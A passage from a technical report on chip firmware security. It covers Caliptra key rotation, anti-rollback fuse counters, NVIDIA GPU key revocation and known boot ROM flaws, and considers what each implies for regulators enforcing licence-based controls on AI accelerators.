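- If the chip is locked but the blob is missing or damaged, the ROM tries to recover, either from a backup copy or through an exchange with someone who can prove authority over the chip. If that fails, the boot stops with a fatal error.

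The owner's key can change because it is stored outside the fuses, in a record the chip can authenticate. For the owner's key, the fuses hold only a small array that tracks whether the chip is locked. This adds a new way for a machine to fail, because the chip will not start if the owner loses both the record and the recovery credentials. The vendor's hash has no equivalent record.

### What an owner can do when the vendor's keys leak

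If a cloud company has fused a hash of its own public keys into its chips, a thief who steals the vendor's current ECC and LMS private keys can sign firmware as the vendor, but that firmware won't boot on the company's machines without the company's signatures too. This holds even if the vendor has no spare keys left. On a chip that checks only the vendor's signature, the same theft would leave no cryptographic barrier to the thief's firmware.

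The company can also refuse to sign any release until the vendor issues one signed with uncompromised keys. It then signs that release, restarts its machines and checks their attestations to confirm they are running it.

A company that owns the chips cannot fix a dangerous firmware bug without the vendor, because the ROM always requires the vendor's signatures. The company may also be unable to cancel stolen keys, which requires burning fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who can burn fuses in the field but leaves the design of that control to them, and some may allow only themselves to do it.

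The second signature does little to protect owners who never set a hash, since the thief can supply owner keys too. All of these protections depend on the ROM working as designed, and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* records a flaw in the Caliptra ROM's update path that undermines secure boot in subsystem mode.

The owner's signature protects the owner from thieves and from the vendor, but the arrangement is much weaker for governance. A regulator that wants to limit what a chip may do has to guard against the owner, who already holds one of the two sets of keys. An owner who also obtained the vendor's private keys could sign both halves of a firmware file that leaves out the licence check.

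Vendors hold another secret that can leak, the random value put in each chip's fuses at manufacture. The chip derives its device identity key from this value, so someone who copied it in the factory could impersonate the chip and send false attestations. The identity that the vendor certifies can't be renewed, but when the chip arrives, its owner can add random data, called field entropy, to a separate set of fuses. The chip then derives a second identity that a thief with only the factory value can't compute. CHIPS Alliance warns that the owner must register this new identity through a process that doesn't rely on the old one alone, because the thief could otherwise register a fake. The fuses hold 32 bytes of field entropy, divided into a few slots, so an owner can add field entropy only a few times.

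### Why each firmware file has two kinds of signature

LMS and ML-DSA are designed to withstand a quantum computer that could break ECC, but they have been used much less, and someone may find a weakness in one of them or in its code. Caliptra requires both an ECC signature and an LMS or ML-DSA signature, so its signature check stays secure as long as one of the two schemes remains unbroken.

The pairing also limits what a vendor can do if ECC is broken. The ROM can't be changed, so it would still require a valid ECC signature from the vendor, and a vendor that cancelled all four ECC keys would make its own chips unbootable. The vendor would have to keep producing ECC signatures that no longer proved anything and rely on the quantum-resistant signature. Switching to a spare ECC key would help little. Caliptra's lists hold only hashes of the keys, so an attacker can't see a spare's full public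 key until the vendor starts signing with it, but from then on the attacker could break it.

### Moving chips that are already fused

Post-quantum migration is a key rotation to a different scheme, so the boot ROM must already contain code for the new scheme, and the chip must have a fused hash that covers a key of the new type. An ordinary firmware update can't add either. A maker could add quantum-resistant checks to later boot stages, but the first piece of firmware would still depend on the old root.

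A chip maker using Caliptra has to choose its signature algorithms early. Caliptra added ML-DSA in version 2.0, which the Open Compute Project released in July 2025, sixteen months after version 1.0. A chip built with the version 1.0 ROM can't verify an ML-DSA signature on its first firmware, whatever its owner installs later. A newer chip fused for ECC and LMS can't switch to ECC and ML-DSA under the same vendor hash, because that hash covers the vendor's list of quantum-resistant keys and the switch would change the list. A vendor might want to switch because LMS requires it to track which one-time keys it has used. Signing two different messages with the same one-time key can let an attacker forge signatures, and ML-DSA has no such limit.

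The main specification says that the US National Security Agency requested LMS by 2025 in CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems. When the agency published that list in 2022, it set 2030 as the date by which software and firmware signing for those systems should use only the new schemes. The dates bind only those systems and their suppliers. But a server chip sold in 2024 could easily still be running in 2030, and if its ROM can verify only conventional signatures, replacing the chip is the only way to meet the rule at the root of trust.

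### Can a vendor add a new hash after the chip is sold?

In subsystem mode, the vendor can store more than one key hash. The Provisioning Guide's reference layout has sixteen slots for vendor hashes, each with its own LMS or ML-DSA setting and its own revocation masks. The second controller selects a slot and passes its hash to Caliptra, which still checks only one hash at each boot. The sixteen slots take 768 bytes of fuses and could cover up to 64 ECC keys. A vendor could burn one hash that covers LMS keys and another that covers ML-DSA keys to keep the option of migrating to either algorithm.

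It is less clear whether the vendor can fill an empty slot years later. The guide's table assigns all sixteen hashes to the manufacturing stage and only the revocation masks to the field, but the guide also allows further fuse programming in the field wherever the factory has not locked that group of fuses. According to the firmware documentation for the second controller, its ROM normally locks the selected slot and every higher one at each start, but a hardware setting makes it skip the lock so that later code could write hashes into the higher slots. CHIPS Alliance calls this provisioning mode, which suggests factory use, and the documentation gives no procedure for sending a new vendor hash to a chip in a customer's data centre.

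The hardware appears to allow a vendor key hash to be added after the chip is sold, but the chip maker would have to design the process. Deciding who authorises it would be the hard part, because anyone who can add a vendor hash can install a new root of trust. CHIPS Alliance notes that in the current version, later firmware can still change the lock after the ROM has set it, so the hashes are safe only if that firmware does not corrupt them. A thief who can sign such firmware could therefore fill an empty slot, as with blank slots on other chips. Filling every slot at the factory would leave none empty, but the chip maker would have to choose the type of every spare key before the first sale.

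## How does a chip refuse old but validly signed firmware?

A chip refuses firmware if the version number in the signed file is below a minimum stored in its fuses. The signature check can't do this, because a release's signature stays valid even after a security flaw is found in it. With only a signature check, anyone who can write to the chip's flash memory could reinstall the flawed release after an update. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a page in the developer guide for its DRIVE car computers, gives this as the reason for a separate version check. PC makers have the same problem with old boot loaders.

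CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers Caliptra, assumes an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for example through flash, a recovery interface or a network server. The owner of a chip with a governance key has that control, and may want to run old firmware even if it has no flaw. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a firmware update adds the licence check to chips already sold, so the previous release would run without licences. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they first install the update, and manufacturers to raise it in the factory on new chips.

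### The number in the firmware and the minimum in the fuses

Caliptra compares security version numbers (SVNs), which need not match ordinary release numbers. A manufacturer can ship ten releases with the same SVN and raise it only after fixing a flaw serious enough to justify excluding older firmware. The firmware file's signatures cover the SVN, so changing it invalidates them.

In subsystem mode, where Caliptra also authorises the rest of the chip's firmware, the check at power-on works as follows:

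1. The ROM of the second controller reads the minimum SVNs from the fuses and copies them into Caliptra's registers.

2. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signatures and compares its SVN with the minimum. If the SVN is lower, the ROM rejects the firmware even though the signatures are valid.

3. If the SVN is higher than the minimum, Caliptra sends the second controller a request to raise the minimum.

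4. The second controller's ROM burns the extra fuse bits.

CHIPS Alliance lets only the ROM burn these fuses, so that an attacker who exploits a bug in firmware loaded later can't raise the minimum SVN to a number of their choosing. The ROM acts only on SVNs in files whose signatures it or Caliptra has checked. The second controller's firmware still checks SVNs when an update arrives, so it can reject an old file before installing it.

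According to the Open Compute Project, the attestation certificate that Caliptra's ROM issues at start-up contains both the firmware's SVN and the minimum SVN in the fuses. A remote checker can therefore tell whether a chip would refuse the old release or merely runs new firmware. Petrie wants regulators to have this evidence. Caliptra reads its fuses only at a full restart, so after a burn the certificate would probably show the old minimum until the next full restart.

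### Counting with bits that only go up

A fuse counter can't use ordinary binary numbers because burnt fuses can't be cleared. Seven is 0111 in binary and eight is 1000, so moving from 7 to 8 would mean clearing three fuses. If the chip burned only the fourth fuse, the counter would read 1111, or 15, and the chip would reject versions 8 to 14 as well.

Caliptra instead represents a minimum of *n* by burning *n* bits in a row, so raising the minimum from 3 to 4 burns one more bit and changes 111 to 1111. CHIPS Alliance calls this one-hot encoding, although engineers often use that term for a code with a single 1. NVIDIA calls it thermometer encoding because the row of ones grows like the mercury in a thermometer. It takes far more fuses than binary. For example, one Microchip part uses 255 fuses for a counter whose value would fit in 8 bits of binary.

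The counter must also read correctly when some fuses are faulty. Error-correcting codes, the usual protection for stored data, are a poor fit because their check bits would also be fuses and would need to change with every increase. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* warns that such a code would probably fail after the second burn. It recommends storing each bit three times and reading it as 1 if any copy is 1, because a fuse is much more likely to stay stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 on its own.

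Caliptra's reference fuse layout gives the firmware counter 128 fuses. A chip maker that kept this layout and used software to store each bit in three fuses would have room for only 42 increases, fewer than the 64 that the Open Compute Project requires. To meet that requirement, it would have to enlarge the field or build the redundancy into the fuse hardware.

An interrupted burn does no harm, because the minimum never falls below its old value and the chip finishes the burn at the next start. Suppose a chip is raising its minimum from 7 to 10 and loses power after burning the eighth bit. When it restarts, it reads a minimum of 8, so the new firmware, at SVN 10, still passes. The ROM then compares the requested minimum with the one in the fuses and burns the remaining two bits.

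### Running version 10 with a minimum of 7

Operators sometimes have good reason to go back a version, for example when a new release crashes on their machines. The Open Compute Project calls it critical that the largest cloud companies can both block old firmware and return to an earlier release. To allow both, CHIPS Alliance lets a release carry two numbers, its own security version number (SVN) and the minimum SVN the chip should enforce.

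For example, a release might have a security version number (SVN) of 10 and a minimum of 7. A chip running it also accepts versions 7, 8 and 9, but not 6. If version 10 causes trouble, the operator can return to version 8. If the manufacturer later finds a flaw in versions 7 and 8, it can issue version 11 with a minimum of 9. When the chip starts version 11, it burns two more bits and then runs only versions 9 and above. The operator can therefore test a new release before giving up the old ones.

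CHIPS Alliance presents this separation between a release's security version number (SVN) and the minimum the chip accepts as a general rule. Its own list of what sets each minimum, however, allows it only for the firmware of individual components elsewhere on the chip and for the list that holds those components' version numbers. For Caliptra's own firmware, and for the signed manifest that covers the rest of the chip, the new minimum is the SVN of the release itself. Starting a release of either with SVN 10 would raise the minimum to 10 and rule out SVNs 7 to 9. A manufacturer that wants to allow a return to earlier releases of either has to give several releases the same SVN.

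The component counters are also small. In the sample configuration each has 8 bits, and the ROM rejects an entry if its version or minimum version is too large for the counter. It would therefore reject a component at version 10, even with a minimum of 7.

### What a higher minimum costs

Nobody can lower a minimum that someone raised by mistake. Suppose an engineer means to raise the minimum from 1 to 2 but types 12. Every chip that boots the release burns eleven bits and then refuses all earlier firmware. Any later release must have an SVN of at least 12. If the mistaken release also has a serious bug, operators can't go back to earlier firmware while they wait for a fix. Caliptra's fuses include a field for the highest SVN the chip will accept in its main manifest, which might catch an error like this if the chip maker sets it.

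The counter can also run out of bits. A counter with 64 bits lasts a little over five years if the minimum rises once a month, or sixteen if it rises once a quarter. An 8-bit component counter lasts only two years at the quarterly rate. A chip with a full counter still works and enforces the highest minimum. It can still take updates that carry the highest SVN, but it can no longer reject older releases with that SVN. CHIPS Alliance expects full counters to be rare because a release can move to a higher SVN without raising the minimum. That helps less for components, where the release's own SVN must also fit in the counter.

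A chip keeps its minimum security version number (SVN) when it changes owners. Caliptra's ownership transfer replaces the owner's keys but doesn't change the SVN fuses. The buyer of a used server therefore can't install an older release it has already tested if the previous owner raised the minimum above that release's SVN. The buyer can also raise the minimum only by the number of increments the previous owner left unused.

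Chip makers can also turn the protection off. Burning Caliptra's "anti-rollback disable" fuse stops the ROM from rejecting old firmware and from burning SVN fuses. CHIPS Alliance intends the fuse for development machines and says nobody should burn it on chips that go to customers, though the Open Compute Project also allows it for manufacturers that handle rollback with a separate security chip. The attestation includes the fuse's state, so a remote checker could refuse to trust a chip with the fuse burned.

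### Ratcheting on NVIDIA's car computers

NVIDIA calls the same method ratcheting, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn only one way. Its DRIVE computers run driver-assistance and self-driving software, and several companies help decide what runs on them. NVIDIA writes some of the firmware and the carmaker writes the rest.

For NVIDIA's own firmware, the minimum version is the sum of two numbers in fuses. NVIDIA burns the first on its production line and says software can't change it afterwards. Because the factory writes it once, it can be an ordinary binary number. The second is a thermometer counter that can rise after the car is sold. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, in an earlier edition of the guide, gives sizes for MB1, one of the first pieces of firmware to run. The factory number has 7 bits and can reach 127, while the field counter has 32 bits and can reach only 32. A chip with a factory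 number of 3 and two burnt bits in the field counter would need MB1 version 5 or later. At one increase a quarter, the field counter would last eight years, which is less than the working life of many cars.

The field counter advances only if the carmaker has burned a separate opt-in fuse. NVIDIA's *Opt-in Fuse* says the MB2 bootloader stage reads this single bit before it raises the minimum version, and that only software enforces this check. Without the opt-in, the minimum stays where the factory set it, so flawed firmware that NVIDIA released after the chip was made will keep passing the version check, however many fixes the carmaker installs. NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, updated in August 2026, still lists the opt-in fuse among its topics.

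Anti-rollback is on by default in a new Caliptra chip, but someone can permanently disable it by burning a fuse. On a new DRIVE chip, field updates to the minimum firmware version are off until the carmaker burns a fuse that permanently enables them. A regulator would want the DRIVE fuse burned, the Caliptra fuse left intact, and attestation to cover both.

Even after opt-in, the minimum can lag behind the firmware. The bootloader burns fuses only if the supply voltages and the chip's temperature are suitable. Otherwise it continues booting and tries again at the next start. It also raises the minimum only as far as the older of the two copies of the boot software. If copy A is at version 5 and copy B is at version 4, it raises the minimum to 4, because a minimum of 5 would leave copy B unable to start. It can then lock the fuses before the operating system loads, to prevent what NVIDIA calls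 "malicious over-ratcheting", in which an attacker raises the minimum above the version of any existing firmware.

There aren't enough fuses to give every piece of software its own counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson Orin modules use a single counter instead. One signed configuration file lists the minimum versions of MB2 and everything after it, and only that file has a counter in fuses, with 128 steps. In NVIDIA's example, the file requires version 3 of the UEFI firmware, which starts the operating system. If someone installs version 1, the module compares the two numbers and stops. Whenever the manufacturer raises a minimum, it also has to raise the file's own version, because otherwise an attacker could bring back the old file with its lower minimums.

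### Counting used licences

Petrie's licences raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because the chip has to keep a record of which ones it has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can write over it. Signing the record doesn't help, because the owner can save an early signed copy and restore it later.

Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, with the kind of counter that already protects the firmware version. He guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s of unused bits", and notes that NVIDIA's public description of the H100 doesn't give the number left. The table shows how long 120 spare bits would last if each licence used one bit, and how long they would last if the chip also stored each bit three times, as Caliptra does.

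| Length of each licence | Licences a year | 120 bits last | 120 bits last with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 30 years | 10 years |
| One month | 12 | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| One week | 52 | 2.3 years | 9 months |

Petrie's sample licence of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles lasts just under a week, so it falls in the last row. Restarts shorten these times further, because in his design a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence. A chip on monthly licences that restarts four extra times a year uses 16 bits a year, so its 120 bits last seven and a half years.

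Longer licences save bits but weaken control. A stolen chip with a fresh three-month licence can run for three months, and longer if the thief also has unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

A chip accepts only licences numbered higher than any it has used. If it skips from licence 9 to licence 12, a thermometer counter burns three bits and the chip can no longer use licences 10 and 11. Once the last bit is burned, the chip cannot mark another licence as used, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will then refuse every licence or accept old ones repeatedly.

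Petrie's alternative needs no counter for licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs and returns it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs another signed request. An old reply is useless because it contains old random data.

This makes every start depend on the regulator. After a power cut at a large data centre, thousands of chips would need signatures before they could do any work. At an isolated site, someone would have to carry requests out and replies back in. If the regulator lost its key, chips would stop at their next restart, even if they had just received an authorisation. The chip still needs a firmware counter, because firmware from before the scheme would never send a request.

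### Why revocation and anti-rollback need each other

A chip also needs revocation, because a minimum version can't stop someone who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key and can sign firmware with any security version number (SVN). But revocation is a poor substitute for a version counter. Without a counter, a manufacturer could block a flawed release only by cancelling the key that signed it, and would then have to sign its current firmware again with a spare key. A Caliptra chip with four conventional keys allows this three times, whereas its firmware counter allows at least 64 increases.

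Many of the keys a chip relies on have no revocation fuse. Those stored in firmware, such as the regulator's public key in Petrie's firmware, are instead revoked by raising the minimum version the chip accepts. The Open Compute Project's numbered key lists work on the same principle.

Anti-rollback depends on a sound signature check, because without one an attacker could write a higher version number into old firmware. Jetson Orin can compare the versions of MB2 and later software without secure boot, but NVIDIA strongly recommends turning secure boot on.

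A manufacturer recovering from a stolen key has to account for both sets of fuses. Suppose Caliptra's minimum is 8 and a thief signs firmware with an SVN of 40. Any chip that runs it will raise its minimum to 40. The manufacturer can revoke the stolen key and issue a clean release signed with a spare, but if that release has an SVN of 9, the chips that ran the thief's firmware will reject it. The clean release needs an SVN of at least 40, so the manufacturer has to find the highest minimum in the fleet before choosing the number.

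## What is publicly known about keys and rollback in today's AI accelerators?

NVIDIA's public documents show that its data-centre GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that a security chip on some H100 cards can block old firmware and cancel keys. The documents discussed below don't give the number of root keys in a GPU, the procedure for cancelling one or the number of times the minimum firmware version can still be raised. NVIDIA is more open about its Jetson modules and car computers, whose guides give the sizes of some fuse counters.

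This section covers only NVIDIA's products, not the data-centre accelerators of AMD, Google or Huawei. AMD's Versal chips are a different product family, and the published plans to use Caliptra don't identify any AMD or Google model.

### Firmware protection by generation

NVIDIA says in a post about the H100's security features that its GPUs have authenticated their firmware with AES since Volta, the generation of the V100, which went on sale in 2017. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same secret key creates an authentication code and checks it. A chip that relied on AES alone would have to contain a secret that, if leaked, could be used to authenticate an attacker's firmware. NVIDIA doesn't say in the post whether Volta also checked public-key signatures.

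The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or timing to make it skip a check. They also added what NVIDIA calls "firmware revocation". The post doesn't define the term, which could mean a rising minimum version, a list of blocked releases or cancelled signing keys.

Hopper, the generation of the H100, added an "on-die root of trust" and measured boot, in which the GPU records hashes of its firmware for use in attestation. NVIDIA's labels are not quite consistent, because it also told Ampere customers that their GPUs had a root of trust inside them. The likeliest explanation is that Hopper was the first generation with a separate processor for the job. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* supports this. On Ampere, start-up began in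 the boot ROM of a microcontroller called SEC2 and passed through several stages, which the driver on the host computer had to coordinate. Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, start like this instead:

1. When power arrives, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from a boot ROM inside the GPU. It doesn't need the host computer's processor.

2. The driver waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.

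3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the next piece of firmware, called the FMC. The message also contains a hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.

4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.

5. The FMC authenticates and starts GSP-RM, the firmware that manages the GPU while it is in use.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP presumably compares it with a stored reference, as other secure boot designs do. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this comparison, which driver authors don't need to understand, so it doesn't show whether the FSP holds one hash or several, or whether it checks revocation fuses. It also doesn't mention a quantum-resistant signature alongside the RSA one at this step.

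### The security chip beside the GPU

The H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, has a second root of trust outside the GPU. NVIDIA (2024) calls this chip the CEC in its product brief and says it implements "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC checks the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start from it. That memory, which the brief calls a ROM, is a rewritable one-megabyte chip, separate from the boot ROM fixed in the silicon. The CEC also supports remote attestation, recovery, and firmware updates that don't pass through the server's operating system. The brief gives no key count, counter size or revocation procedure.

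According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the external chip authenticates the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's boot ROM then checks it again. If that is right, NVIDIA could in principle cancel a key at either check.

An episode from the Ampere generation shows what the external chip contributed. During a severe shortage of the part, NVIDIA began selling some cards without it. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an undated customer notice hosted by the reseller Colfax, covers six products, including the 80-gigabyte A100 on a plug-in card. It probably dates from around March 2022, when NVIDIA (2023) records adding a "Root of Trust Feature Set" table to the brief for one of the six, the A16. The notice compares the two versions:

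| Feature | Card with the external chip | Card without it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and secure firmware update | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware rollback protection | Yes | Yes |
| Option to disable updates from the host | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware attestation | Yes | No |
| Key revocation | Yes | No |
| Updates that bypass the operating system | Yes | No |

Removing the external chip eliminated key revocation but not rollback protection, so an Ampere GPU must have had its own way to enforce a minimum version. NVIDIA could therefore revoke a leaked key on some A100 cards but not on others with the same name, and buyers had to check the part number to tell them apart. NVIDIA expected the remaining protection to be enough for most customers and told those with special regulatory requirements to review the change.

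The notice doesn't settle the question for Hopper, because NVIDIA may have built key revocation into the FSP. But the only explicit mention of key revocation for the H100 is as a function of the external chip. Where revocation happens matters more for governance than for ordinary security. A chip on the circuit board can work well against the remote attackers a cloud company wants to keep out, but a regulator has to consider an owner who has the card in hand and can reach a separate chip more easily than circuits inside the GPU.

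### Two rollbacks that NVIDIA does not support

NVIDIA's instructions to operators include some restrictions on returning to old firmware. For example, the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that anyone using Secure AI with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later on HGX, NVIDIA's server platform for linked GPUs, cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Secure AI is NVIDIA's name for its confidential-computing modes, which hide a customer's data and code from whoever runs the machine.

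NVIDIA says rollback "is not supported" but gives no reason. The GPU may refuse the old firmware because the minimum version it accepts has risen, or it may still load the old firmware but without the confidential modes. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) sets 1.8.0 as the minimum version for confidential computing on the H100 and H200, which fits either explanation. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, updated in July 2026, lists a procedure for "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so NVIDIA evidently permits some downgrades on its own Hopper servers.

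A one-way firmware update can leave operators stuck with a fault. Version 1.6.0 of the same firmware made GPUs more likely to drop off the server's internal connection during a power cycle, and version 1.7.0 fixed this. If 1.8.0 had a similar fault, operators of confidential workloads would have to wait for a new release.

The second case is the DGX B200, a Blackwell server. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* covers the server's retimers, small chips that clean up and resend high-speed signals inside the machine. After an operator installs the retimer firmware from bundle 26.07.1, an attempt to return the retimers to an older bundle fails, even though the retimer firmware version is the same in both bundles. NVIDIA calls the failure "a design limitation — not a version mismatch".

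NVIDIA's explanation doesn't mention a change of key or signature, so it gives no evidence that either caused the failure. An ordinary minimum-version check wouldn't explain it, because a chip that accepts version 5 should accept version 5 again. A new signing key could cause the failure if the old bundle held a copy signed with a cancelled key, and a change in the update software could also cause it. An outsider can't tell from the documentation which explanation is right.

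Updating the B200 GPU's start-up firmware directly from an early release to a recent one can fail with a message that image verification failed. The message suggests a rejected signature, but NVIDIA attributes the failure to incompatible data structures and tells operators to install an intermediate release first. B200 operators also have to download firmware themselves, so a release that cancelled a key would reach only the machines whose operators installed it.

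### Revoking a GPU's identity online

NVIDIA documents one kind of revocation for the H100, which applies to the GPU's identity. Every H100 has its own device identity key. NVIDIA burns the private half into the GPU's fuses and uses the public half to issue a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

Before customers send confidential data to a GPU, they are meant to check the GPU's certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority. They also ask an NVIDIA server whether the certificate is still valid, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check the status of a single certificate. If it is valid, they examine the GPU's signed attestation report.

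If someone extracted the identity key from one GPU, they could sign false attestations in its name, so NVIDIA would mark the GPU's certificate as revoked. Customers who checked the certificate's status would learn that they shouldn't trust the GPU. The GPU itself would still start the same firmware and run jobs for anyone who didn't check.

Unlike an online revocation, a burnt revocation fuse is enforced by the chip itself, even offline. An online revocation uses up no spare keys, can target one GPU among millions, and can be reversed by the issuer. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix refers to a "CERTHOLD" status for the reference files that list a GPU's expected firmware measurements. In the usual certificate standard, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift.

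Online revocation depends on customers checking a GPU's status against current data. NVIDIA lets isolated sites verify a GPU locally, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date. The GPU's user also controls the check. In confidential mode, the driver blocks work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set, and either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user can set it. In ordinary mode, the confidential-computing features are all inactive. The system protects customers from a GPU they shouldn't trust, but doesn't stop its owner from using it.

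Under Petrie's licensing design, a regulator could strengthen online revocation by refusing licences to any chip whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked. That wouldn't help if the firmware signing key leaked, because GPUs would still accept firmware signed with that key even if NVIDIA revoked every certificate it had issued.

Online revocation also doesn't give a GPU a new identity. The private key is burned into fuses and can't be replaced, so a new certificate for a stolen key would be useless. A Caliptra chip can adopt a second identity key when its owner adds field entropy, but NVIDIA's post describes no way for an H100 to do the same.

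### Judging a governance scheme from outside

Petrie called public documentation on AI chip security "quite limited" when he assessed whether the H100 could enforce licences. He relied on the product brief's sentence about the external chip. He reasoned that rollback protection needs memory the owner can't rewrite, so the H100 must have the kind his licence counter needs.

The location of that memory is uncertain. The brief attributes rollback protection to the external chip, so the protected memory might be there rather than in the GPU, where the licence check would run. The Ampere notice makes it more likely that the GPU has some of its own, because cards without the external chip kept their rollback protection.

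The published material does not give the number of root keys in the H100, and that number could change the assessment of a whole scheme. If the H100 had three root keys and the last could not be revoked, as on Jetson Orin, NVIDIA could recover from two leaks, whereas with only one key it could recover from none.

Two terms in NVIDIA's documents can also mislead readers looking for these figures. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions "key slots", but those hold temporary encryption keys that disappear when a virtual machine shuts down. NVIDIA's release notes say that Blackwell's confidential mode does not yet support "key rotation", which here means replacing temporary encryption keys. Neither passage is about the keys that sign firmware. The white paper lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing is meant to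 resist, but does not explain how the protection works. It describes NVIDIA's signature on GPU firmware but no equivalent of the owner's signature in Caliptra.

Attestation might fill part of the gap. Petrie wanted a chip's report to include its minimum firmware version, but didn't know whether NVIDIA's already did. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, each external root of trust returns 64 measurements covering itself and the component it protects. NVIDIA's published reference values omit device-specific measurements, and NVIDIA advises that software checking a report ignore anything not in the reference. Two GPUs running the same firmware can have different minimum versions if one once ran a newer release, so a standard check might skip the minimum even if a report included it.

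Outside testing would help only a little. A researcher could try to install old firmware on an H100 and see whether the GPU refuses it, but a refusal could come from a raised minimum version, a cancelled key or, as with the B200 retimers, a cause NVIDIA doesn't explain. Even a clear result wouldn't show how many keys or version steps were left.

Keeping the number of keys secret does not make signatures stronger, and OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their key layouts. NVIDIA may still prefer not to help attackers who have physical access, or may share the details privately, as AMD does with its Versal security manual. A regulator could demand the same access before relying on the chips. Petrie also wants auditors and independent researchers to examine any licensing design, because chip makers have their own reasons to limit cost and disruption. If NVIDIA disclosed these details only to a regulator,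 those researchers could not check them, and neither could a foreign government asked to trust the same GPUs under a treaty.

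## What happens when the boot ROM itself is flawed?

A chip's spare keys and version steps, however many it has, work only if its boot ROM does. The ROM reads the revocation bits and makes every other check, so an attacker who takes control of the processor during this first stage of boot can skip all the checks and run any code.

A boot ROM flaw is harder to recover from than a stolen key. A stolen key works only while the chip accepts it, so the manufacturer can respond by revoking it. Someone exploiting a flawed boot ROM needs no key, so the chip would still run the attacker's code even if the manufacturer revoked every root key but the last and raised the minimum version to its limit. An update cannot repair the ROM either, as Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains in the iPhone's case.

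The attacker may also reach secrets that later firmware would have hidden. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reports that Katherine Temkin, who helped discover a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1 processor, warned that it exposed secrets burned into the chip's fuses. If those secrets included a device identity key, the attacker could forge the chip's attestations.

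### Flaws in phones, consoles and PCs

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the boot ROMs of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, along with working exploit code. The firm coordinated the disclosure with Apple before publishing. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) lists the affected phones as the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11 series. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) adds the S4 and S5 chips, used in some Apple Watches.

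The flaw combines two errors. Under some conditions the chip's USB controller, which receives data over the cable, writes outside the memory set aside for it. Paradigm Shift thinks this bug is in the controller's circuits. The boot ROM should limit which memory the controller can reach, but on these chips it configures that protection wrongly. The older A11 isn't vulnerable because its USB driver resets the controller after each packet, and the A14 and later chips appear to configure the protection correctly. The A13 also has a defence that detects some kinds of tampering with memory, which made the researchers' work much harder but didn't stop them.

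An earlier Apple flaw, public since September 2019, affects the A5 to A11 chips, which are used in the iPhone 4S through to the iPhone X and in some iPads, watches and Apple TV boxes. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that tracks software vulnerabilities, attribute it to a "use-after-free" error, in which code keeps using memory after releasing it. Sims reports in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that the flaw later provided a way around the security chips in some Macs. Sims also notes that the iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS, so a phone with up-to-date software can have a boot ROM that nobody can repair.

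The Tegra X1, best known as the processor in Nintendo's Switch console, has a boot ROM flaw that was disclosed in April 2018. The flaw is a buffer overflow, in which the ROM accepts more data than fits in the space reserved for it. It occurs in a USB recovery mode meant for rescuing devices that no longer start. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the flaw also affects some other Tegra mobile processors released before 2016. NVIDIA designed these chips, but its data-centre GPUs start from a different boot ROM, so the case gives no direct evidence about them.

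Intel's flaw was in the boot ROM of the Converged Security and Management Engine, a security processor inside the chipset. Intel learned of it from a partner and issued an advisory in May 2019, SecurityWeek reported. The security company Positive Technologies later found it independently. In *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, the company said that most Intel chipsets of the previous five years had the flaw. It also said that an attacker could undetectably extract a key from the chipset and forge the attestations that depend on it.

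The flaw probably affects servers as well as PCs. Intel's own paper on the flaw (Intel, 2020) includes a section on its impact on client and server systems. A news report copied to a mailing list, Nexa's *CVE-2019-0090 flaw affects Intel Chips released in the last 5 years*, lists Intel's server firmware among the affected products.

### Which remedies reach chips already sold?

Software that loads after the boot ROM can limit the damage. Intel released mitigations and told customers to keep their systems updated, according to IT Pro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*. According to the account that Nexa copied, Positive Technologies considered the patches incomplete and recommended disabling encryption that relied on the flawed component. Updates also can't protect a key that an attacker has already copied.

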